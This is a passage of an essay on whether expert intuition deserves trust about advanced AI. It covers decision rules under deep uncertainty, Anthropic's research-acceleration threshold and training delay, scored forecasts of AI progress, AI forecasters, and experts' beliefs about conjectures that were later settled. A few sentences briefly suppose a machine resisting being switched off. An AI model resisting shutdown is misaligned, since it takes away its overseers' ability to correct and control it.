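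Andreas Mogensen (2021), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, combined this ignorance with a permissive rule that lets a person choose any option unless another is better under every probability in the range. Together, these imply that someone who wants to do the most good over all time may be free to support a charity that grants wishes to sick children over one that prevents malaria, although the second saves far more lives in the near term. Some readers will reject the rule because of this result, while others will accept the result because they think we know that little about the long term.

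Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in the essay series *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, disputes the idea that intuition can break the tie here. Someone who has thought about a pause for years may feel that it would be good on balance, and may count that feeling as at least faint evidence. But the total effect of an action includes possibilities that nobody has thought of, and a feeling about the total would have to account for them too. People's intuitions developed where they could see the consequences, over days or years, so there is little reason to expect them to be accurate about effects summed over millennia. If we can't tell whether such a feeling is right slightly more often than wrong, its likelihood ratio could be above or below 1, so it doesn't break the tie.

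This argument is persuasive about the sum of all consequences, but it doesn't apply directly to every claim about advanced AI. A person could have no idea whether human survival will make the universe better over a billion years and still have some evidence about whether a machine would resist being switched off. And someone who cares mainly about people alive today, or their grandchildren, doesn't need to estimate the sum of all consequences.

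### Whether doing nothing is also a bet

Critics of this position say that people rely on probabilities even when they decline to state them. A minister who doesn't buy the 1-unit precaution acts like someone who thinks the claim is less than 2% likely. If she is relying on a judgement anyway, she might as well state it.

A choice doesn't reveal a probability. Suppose the minister thought the chance was exactly 2%, which made the precaution worth exactly what it cost. If the price then fell from 1 unit to 0.99, she should buy. But if her range runs from 0.1% to 20%, the discount only lowers the break-even point to 1.98%, which is still within her range, so she is as undecided as before. Her inaction therefore need not mean that she believes the chance is low. She may be following a rule about the burden of proof, or she may have run out of money.

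That answers the objection to her belief, but it doesn't justify her inaction. If the evidence favours neither option, it doesn't favour inaction, so whatever led her to choose inaction needs a separate defence.

Adam Elga (2010) raises a further difficulty in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*. Suppose a person is offered two bets on the same claim, one after the other. The first costs her $10 if the claim is true and pays her $15 if it is false; the second pays her $15 if the claim is true and costs her $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. If her probability for the claim is a range from 10% to 80%, it doesn't settle whether she should take either bet alone, so she may refuse both and lose the chance of a certain $5. She can avoid this by planning for the two bets together, which seems the right response. A government can likewise judge its precautions as a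 set, but it seldom knows which choices it will face next.

### Starting a project and stopping someone else's

The dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel ended with Goertzel's remark that it is easier to use a rough intuition to start a project than to stop someone else's, which leaves open whether it should be easier.

There is a good case for requiring more support for a hunch when it is used to justify a ban than when it guides private investment. Goertzel's backers were putting their own money and time into OpenCog, and they were in a position to find out if their hunch was wrong. A ban would have burdened people who did not share the fear behind it, and would have stopped an experiment that might have shown the fear to be mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial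 beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

But this case assumes that the people who take the risk also bear the loss. Governments don't let a company sell a new medicine because its founder has a rough intuition that it is safe. People who had never heard of OpenCog could complain that Goertzel was imposing a controversial belief on *them*. The point about learning from mistakes also favors caution when the mistake might be fatal. Nobody can undo an extinction, whereas a government can lift a ban, although the agencies and interests that grow up around one may make this slow.

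The number of people able to act also matters. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose ten companies independently consider a dangerous project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any of them may go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Vetoes create the opposite problem. If ten regulators independently assess a safe project, each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, and any one of them can block it, the chance that it is blocked is also about 65%.

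The asymmetry seems justified when failure harms only the people who chose the risk, or when somebody can repair the damage. Advanced AI may meet neither condition, and if so, its builders owe the public reasons as much as their critics do. This does not mean that the Institute's fear justified a ban, since it was no better tested than Goertzel's hope, but a short delay should need less support than a permanent prohibition.

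### Anthropic's threshold

The AI company Anthropic had to make a decision of this kind about itself. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the earlier pace, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change. It applies should Anthropic "observe or expect" that pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. In October 2026 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

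A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the research. There is also a good reason to act on expectation because, as Zinner points out, by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores is already over.

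Observation had not settled the matter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had access to unpublished data, judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

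Anthropic has forecasts, so its expectation may rest on a careful step-by-step argument, but outsiders can't check it. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't pass on because of Anthropic's redactions, and the prospectus does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. For the public, the announcement is therefore much like a report of expert intuition, because it gives a conclusion without a probability, backed by the reputation of the people who reached it.

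That may be enough for a company that restrains only itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic can accept a six-week delay based on a private forecast, much as Goertzel's backers could fund OpenCog.

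Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one Anthropic adopted. The company's policy likewise recommends demanding measures for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. If a government required every company to wait that long, rivals could fairly ask to see the forecasts, especially since a slower race might suit whichever company was ahead. Anthropic says it withheld the material because publishing it could help other developers speed up. An evaluator with full access could still report, without publishing the forecasts, whether they support the conclusion.

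## Whether anyone's judgement about AI progress has proved accurate

Nobody can yet score a forecast of what advanced AI will do to humanity. But people have forecast nearer events, such as when an AI would win gold at a mathematics olympiad or how much AI companies would earn, and by late 2026 many of these forecasts could be scored. The results partly test the four positions. People with long practice in AI should have foreseen its progress better than outsiders did if that practice gives them an intuition for where the technology is going, but no better if a lack of feedback spoils that intuition.

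### Sixty years of predicted dates

Researchers at the Singularity Institute searched the literature from 1950 to 2012 and collected 257 predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. He classed 62 as expert predictions, from people in AI research, software development and similar fields, and 33 as non-expert predictions, from journalists, writers and amateurs.

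The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Armstrong and colleagues later left out the few dates beyond 2100 and reported a standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical date lies from the average, of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Some of that spread arises because people made the predictions over six decades. But if the experts had learned anything about the date from experience, they should still have agreed with one another more closely than the non-experts did.

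People also tended to predict that human-level AI was about the same number of years away, regardless of when they were writing. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years off is appealing because it makes the predictor's work look important and is unlikely to be refuted during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the theory that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

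Someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was twenty years away may yet prove right. But people had been saying it was twenty years away for decades. If they would have said so whether AI was near or far, the prediction has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a bystander should ignore it.

An observer at the time would also have struggled to choose whom to trust. In 1955 four scientists, including Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Some of the four had built computers or programming languages, so they knew firsthand what machines could do. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted that the field's early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, as he thought had happened repeatedly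 before. Armstrong and colleagues concede that, by all reasonable measures, the four scientists should have been more reliable than Dreyfus.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Few of those old predictions were precise enough to score. The Forecasting Research Institute set out to collect better ones. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the answers to 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on these dangers or on threats to humanity in general. They worked through four stages of forecasting and argument. The organisers couldn't check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so they experimented with bonuses for persuasive reasons and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

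In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert saw a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Participants who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement may reflect how dangerous they think the world is in general.

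There are other reasons not to rely heavily on these percentages. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they asked for percentages. One of the organisers expected the wording to sway specialists less, because most had already formed a view. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the roughly eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38%.

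By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four were about what AI could do, and in all four, AI did better than either group had expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
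| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly less surprised by AI progress, but they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had been too optimistic. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better showing on AI may owe something to a general habit of expecting technology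 to advance, and not only to knowledge of the field.

Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the recent trend would continue. The median of everybody's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts and may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which favoured the simple rules.

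The participants who were most and least worried about AI had given similar answers to 45 shorter-range questions, which could explain why short-range accuracy was not linked to views on long-term risk. If two groups expect much the same things to happen by 2025, the events of 2025 can't show which group is right about 2100. The lack of a link therefore doesn't necessarily mean that forecasting skill is useless for judging long-term risk. Some of the questions due in 2030 may separate the groups better. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

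### Forecasts that came due by late 2026

Most forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders mostly predicted slightly faster progress. According to Todd, when those leaders promised something within six months, expecting it within six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

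Todd also scored himself. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was bolder than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they were already earning $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts Todd considered.

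Todd argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to include, so he was not an impartial judge. But he also reported forecasts that support the other side. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now.

The largest forecasting error he found came from AI researchers with long practice in the field. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. An AI solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and almost three decades earlier than the median answer.

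An earlier survey in the same series, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, suggests that researchers may not have had a settled view to report. In 2023, they gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. They gave the same chance that all occupations could be fully automated by 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so researchers gave dates 69 years apart for nearly the same event. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022.

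The Forecasting Research Institute runs a recurring survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For its *Wave 2* report (2025), it questioned 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists, and the others were economists, people in industry and staff of policy institutes. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if spread evenly over fifteen years, and AI did so in the first year. The panellists also disagreed a great deal. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for AI benchmarks were low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on a difficult programming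 test by 2030. By Todd's account, AI had reached 53% on that test by the end of 2025.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The best model at the time could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

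The same round of questions shows that superforecasters have updated their forecasts faster than experts. In the 2022 tournament, they expected slower progress than experts did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert's forecast. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, superforecasters expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050.

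One group foresaw the recent pace of AI progress fairly well. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results a year later.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
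| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for the five benchmarks were mostly close, and one was too high. A new OpenAI model raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, which helped people who answered late. Even so, in January 2025 the forecasters expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd, writing in August, expected by the end of 2026.

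AI Digest had recruited these respondents mainly through social media and its own newsletter, so they were not a representative sample. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They may have understood the technology better than other forecasters, or they may have been inclined to expect fast progress in a year when progress was fast. Respondents who expected machines able to do every job by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

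### Why most forecasts were too slow

Technical knowledge alone does not seem to explain whose predictions came closest. Company leaders, who see models before the public does, were the least wrong, but they also know how much money they are about to spend and can help bring about what they predict. The researchers who said 2054 had plenty of technical knowledge but none of these advantages. The difference is roughly what Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise implies, because leaders learn within months whether the next model was as good as they had expected, while a typical researcher has never had to predict when a famous problem would be solved and then find out the result.

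Perhaps the best forecasters relied little on intuition and simply extended a trend. Todd's account of his errors fits this. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, when following the new one would have been better. He also treated a benchmark score's doubling from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a later rise from 10% to 12%, rather than from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

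But a forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. Suppose a score has gone from 5% to 10% in six months. Adding five points every six months gives 25% after another year and a half, while doubling every six months gives 80%. The forecaster's reason for preferring one curve may well be a feeling, formed by watching many benchmarks, about how such scores usually behave. This kind of judgement meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well, because new scores arrive every few weeks.

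Armstrong and Sotala had pointed out a limit to such methods. They argued that people are fairly good at predicting results that need only more work and money, but bad at predicting results that need a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved. Todd says he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 partly because he suspected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries. On this question, more work and money achieved more than he and most other people had expected.

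Forecasters may also have made one mistake that we are counting many times. Scott Alexander, writing on the blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, reports that some forecasting experts see the whole period this way. AI's abilities tend to improve together, so anyone who underestimated the general pace would miss on nearly every question. If the outcomes of the tournament's four AI questions were independent, superforecasters in effect gave the full set a chance of about 3 in 100,000, and experts about 2 in 1,000. The results would then be about 65 times as probable on the experts' view. If the four outcomes always occurred together, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results would then be less than 4 times as probable on the experts' view.

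A single shared error explains the tournament results well, but it explains less well why forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after several rounds of correction. Forecasters who have learned from underestimating progress should be about as likely to overestimate it next time. Yet those who had seen the results of 2023 and 2024 underestimated it again in 2025, and Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 the top forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

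Alexander also says the usual advice about forecasting may fail for AI. Good forecasters normally start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, and people who reason from first principles and big ideas normally do worse. In AI, the big idea may have been right. Alexander suggests this idea was "scaling laws", the regular way in which models improve as engineers give them more data and computing power.

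If so, that is encouraging for people who trust a theory over past cases, but it supports some theories more than others. Scaling laws summarise measurements that anyone can repeat, and they predicted further measurements of the same kind. Yudkowsky's theory of how a powerful planner would behave has not been tested this way. In earlier decades, the case for trusting past cases over theory would have looked just as convincing. Dreyfus relied on something like a base rate, the field's record of early success followed by disappointment, and his predictions were more accurate than those of scientists who reasoned from what computers could in principle do. Somebody choosing a method in 1965 or in 2022 had no reliable way to know whether theory or past cases would predict better.

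These results should lead most people to expect advanced AI sooner. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would be dangerous. Goertzel has expected rapid progress for decades and still thinks a well-raised machine would probably be kind. A person could also have predicted every benchmark result in the table above without learning anything about what a machine would do once nobody could switch it off.

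### Forecasts over twenty-five years

All the forecasts scored so far looked only a few years ahead. Longer-range forecasts are hard to find in a usable form. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a study of old forecasts that was difficult to learn from, partly because the predictions were too vague to score.

There is one useful exception. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked small groups of foreign-policy specialists and other well-informed people how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change. The last of these forecasts could be checked in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the scores. The paper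 might never have appeared without prodding from Muehlhauser, Goertzel's opponent in 2012.

The specialists did well at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They gave Pakistan, North Korea and India a 71% to 75% chance of going nuclear within 25 years, while the other forecasters gave them 51% to 54%. All three did. Both groups gave Iran about a 50% chance, and it did not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Averaged over all three time spans, the specialists scored 0.034 and the others 0.057. The specialists even beat a rule that used the actual rate at which countries went nuclear, which was not known when the forecasts were made.

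The specialists' accuracy also lasted. One measure of it is how often a group rated a country that later acquired nuclear weapons as more likely to do so than a country that did not. Guessing would score 50%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up, reports that specialists scored 98% over five years and 97% over twenty-five, while non-specialists fell from 93% to 89%. On questions about borders, specialists had no advantage, and both groups fell from about 86% to 75%.

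Tetlock and colleagues accept political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that a specialist can learn which materials, skills and motives a country needs to build a nuclear bomb, and check which countries have them. Borders, by contrast, move for many unrelated local reasons, so knowing about one dispute helps little in predicting the next.

The forecasters judged roughly one country a minute, so they can hardly have reasoned step by step, and none of them had ever received feedback on a 25-year forecast. The nuclear result is therefore probably the best available evidence that expert intuition can forecast decades ahead, and it counts against the claim that no such forecast can deserve trust. But the result is small, since only 4 of the 13 people in the first group and 11 of the 34 in the second were nuclear specialists, and all the positive cases came from just three countries. Tetlock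 and colleagues had also chosen things that change slowly to give forecasters a chance, and they describe the evidence as too weak for sweeping conclusions.

The study also shows a mistake people make when they stretch a short-range judgement over a long period. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A 1% chance each year therefore becomes about 63% over a century. Most of the forecasters raised their estimates too little for longer periods, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. Someone with a feeling about how dangerous AI is now could easily make the same mistake when asked about the risk by 2100.

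Another question in the 1997 study is closer to the question of extinction, because it concerned something that had not happened since 1945. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 11% that anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else. Whoever gives such an event the lower probability looks more skilled until it happens. The superforecasters who gave extinction from AI a probability of 0.38% will therefore outscore the experts for as long as humanity survives, whether or not their estimate was sensible.

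The arrival of advanced AI may be somewhat like the spread of nuclear weapons, in that it depends on chips, electricity, money and skilled people, which a specialist can count. It is harder to predict what such a machine would then do, because nobody has a tested list of conditions under which machines turn against people.

### Forecasters that are machines

AI systems were poor forecasters for years, but that changed in 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably drawn level with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on world events, and according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. These results make it harder to argue that good forecasting depends on tacit knowledge that people pick up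 from living in the world, since AI systems have no such experience.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) questioned the early signs, pointing out in the spring that several AI models had briefly overtaken superforecasters on a preliminary table and then slipped back. Good Judgment sells the services of human superforecasters, so it had a reason to object, but it was right that the models had slipped. Later results are harder to dismiss. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance, compared with 20 a year earlier. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

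Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in his newsletter Telling the Future (2026) that intuitive judgement matters less to forecasting than he once thought. He still thinks AI has worse judgement than people, because it lacks the tacit knowledge of how things tend to go. But people often use such judgement, he argues, in place of analysis that would take them too long. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on past cases and stated reasons. For one question, a system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

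If de Neufville is right, much of what forecasters call intuition is a shortcut that someone could in principle replace with an argument others can check. This weakens the first position in areas with many past cases. Experts in those areas may know more than they can say, but an AI without their experience can reach equally good answers by other means.

An AI forecaster can list its reasons, but the step from those reasons to 35% rather than 45% happens inside a network trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The network may have absorbed much of people's tacit knowledge, and the reasons it lists may not be what produced the number. One could test this by giving other forecasters the written reasons without the final probability. If they arrived at nearly the same figure, the reasons would account for most of the forecast, but if their answers varied widely, something unstated would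 also be contributing.

How developers build these systems also fits what Kahneman and Klein say about feedback. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual AI forecaster as an ordinary language model inside a program that guides it through lengthy research. Developers can restrict the system to information available on some past date, have it forecast events that have since happened, and adjust the program based on its accuracy. They can repeat this as often as they like, which no human forecaster can do. Choosing forecasters by their results also helps. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 AI forecasters did far worse than the team of ten, losing to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

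None of this practice covers advanced AI. AI systems that make forecasts have underestimated AI progress just as people have, and telling one to adopt a faster view does not fix this. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that the system then raises all its estimates without working out what the faster view implies. A better test of long-range skill would be to remove everything an AI knows about modern times and have it forecast the decades after its remaining knowledge ends. If it did well on both slow changes and unprecedented ones, that would be the first substantial record of judgement over such periods, but it would not show whether the people now debating the future of AI have good judgement.

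## How experts' beliefs about unproved mathematical statements turned out

Mathematicians often hold firm beliefs about statements that nobody can yet prove, and sometimes a proof settles the question decades later. We can then compare the experts' judgement with the truth, which nobody can yet do for claims about advanced AI. In 2026, AI systems found so many proofs that many such comparisons became possible. Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems on one night in October. Several of the most important proofs are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so there is little doubt about who was right.

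### Four famous questions

The textbook method of multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices (grids of numbers) takes about 100³, or a million, steps. Since 1969 researchers had found methods that reduced the exponent from 3 to below 2.4. IFLScience reported that most experts expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, which would mean roughly 10,000 steps. In autumn 2026 OpenAI proved that it is 9/4, or roughly 32,000 steps. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the figure than by the prospect of anyone proving that the exponent is above 2.

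The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns shapes with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. It states that any two corners are connected by a path along the edges whose number of steps is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Kalai reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that OpenAI disproved it in November.

According to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, any smooth space with the same basic shape as the four-dimensional sphere can be turned into that sphere without creases or corners. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the conjecture on 4 December with "exotic" spheres.

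The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the estimate given by a simple formula. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November with Anthropic's model Claude, and thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reprints part of his letter about it.

### What experts had expected

We can score a belief about a statement only if somebody recorded the belief before the statement was proved or disproved. Calling a statement a conjecture doesn't show that its proposers believed it. Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai published a conjecture in 2006 about when random structures, such as random networks, acquire a given feature. Kalai recalls that they both thought it outrageous and probably false, but Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham later proved it.

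Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers expected the polynomial Hirsch conjecture to be true and others expected it to be false, but most would not have bet either way. They had some reason for caution, since Francisco Santos had refuted a stricter version in 2010.

Computer scientists were more committed to the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns puzzles called 3-SAT. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on yes-or-no choices, and each condition involves three of the choices. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of choices. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* describes the hypothesis as long believed to be true. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced faster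 methods that refute it, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains.

Another belief, the bunkbed conjecture, concerned two identical networks, one above the other like bunk beds, with vertical links between some matching points. The conjecture is that if some horizontal links are removed at random, a point on the lower level is at least as likely to remain connected to a second point on that level as to the point directly above the second one. According to Spektrum's *Überraschung in der Mathewelt*, people had considered this obvious since the 1980s, and the mathematician Maria Chudnovsky said that everything our brains tell us suggests it should be true. Nikita Gladkov, Igor Pak and Alexandr Zimin found a counterexample in 2024.

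| Statement | What experts expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The exponent of matrix multiplication is 2 | Most expected it | False |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Divided; most would not bet | False |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Long believed | False |
| Bunkbed conjecture | Considered obvious | False |
| Kahn–Kalai conjecture | Its authors thought it probably false | True |

Experts leaned clearly one way in four of these cases and were wrong in all four. But the table is probably not a fair sample, because journalists and bloggers have most reason to mention what experts expected when the result is a surprise. Suppose experts were right about 90 of 100 settled statements, and writers recorded the earlier expectation for all 10 surprises but for only 5 of the 90 confirmations. Experts would then be wrong in 10 of the 15 recorded cases, although their real error rate was 10%.

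Many conjectures turned out to be true. Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979 that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved it in November 2026, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. The statement implies that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications computes a quantity called the permanent of a matrix, although one exists for the nearly identical determinant. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* mentions a proof of a conjecture about permanents that he and Alex Arkhipov made 16 years earlier. Kalai reports that the sunflower conjecture, which he once organised an online collaboration to solve, is correct. People who propose a conjecture usually lean towards believing it, so in most of these cases the experts were probably right.

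A better sample would include every conjecture one expert made, proved or not. The topologist Doug Ravenel published seven related conjectures about when two shapes that look different are the same. According to Quanta Magazine's *An Old Conjecture Falls, Making Spheres a Lot More Complicated* (2023), Michael Hopkins and his collaborators proved six of them, and four younger mathematicians disproved the last in 2023. Six out of seven is a good record, but with so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the long-run success rate runs from 42% to above 99%.

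Polls would be better still, since they record what people believe while the question is open. The best-known ones ask whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch has run three, and the share of respondents who thought P and NP differ rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Nobody can score these answers yet, because the problem is still open. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog Gasarch writes with Lance Fortnow, calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis is settled, and advises readers not to expect AI to solve it soon.

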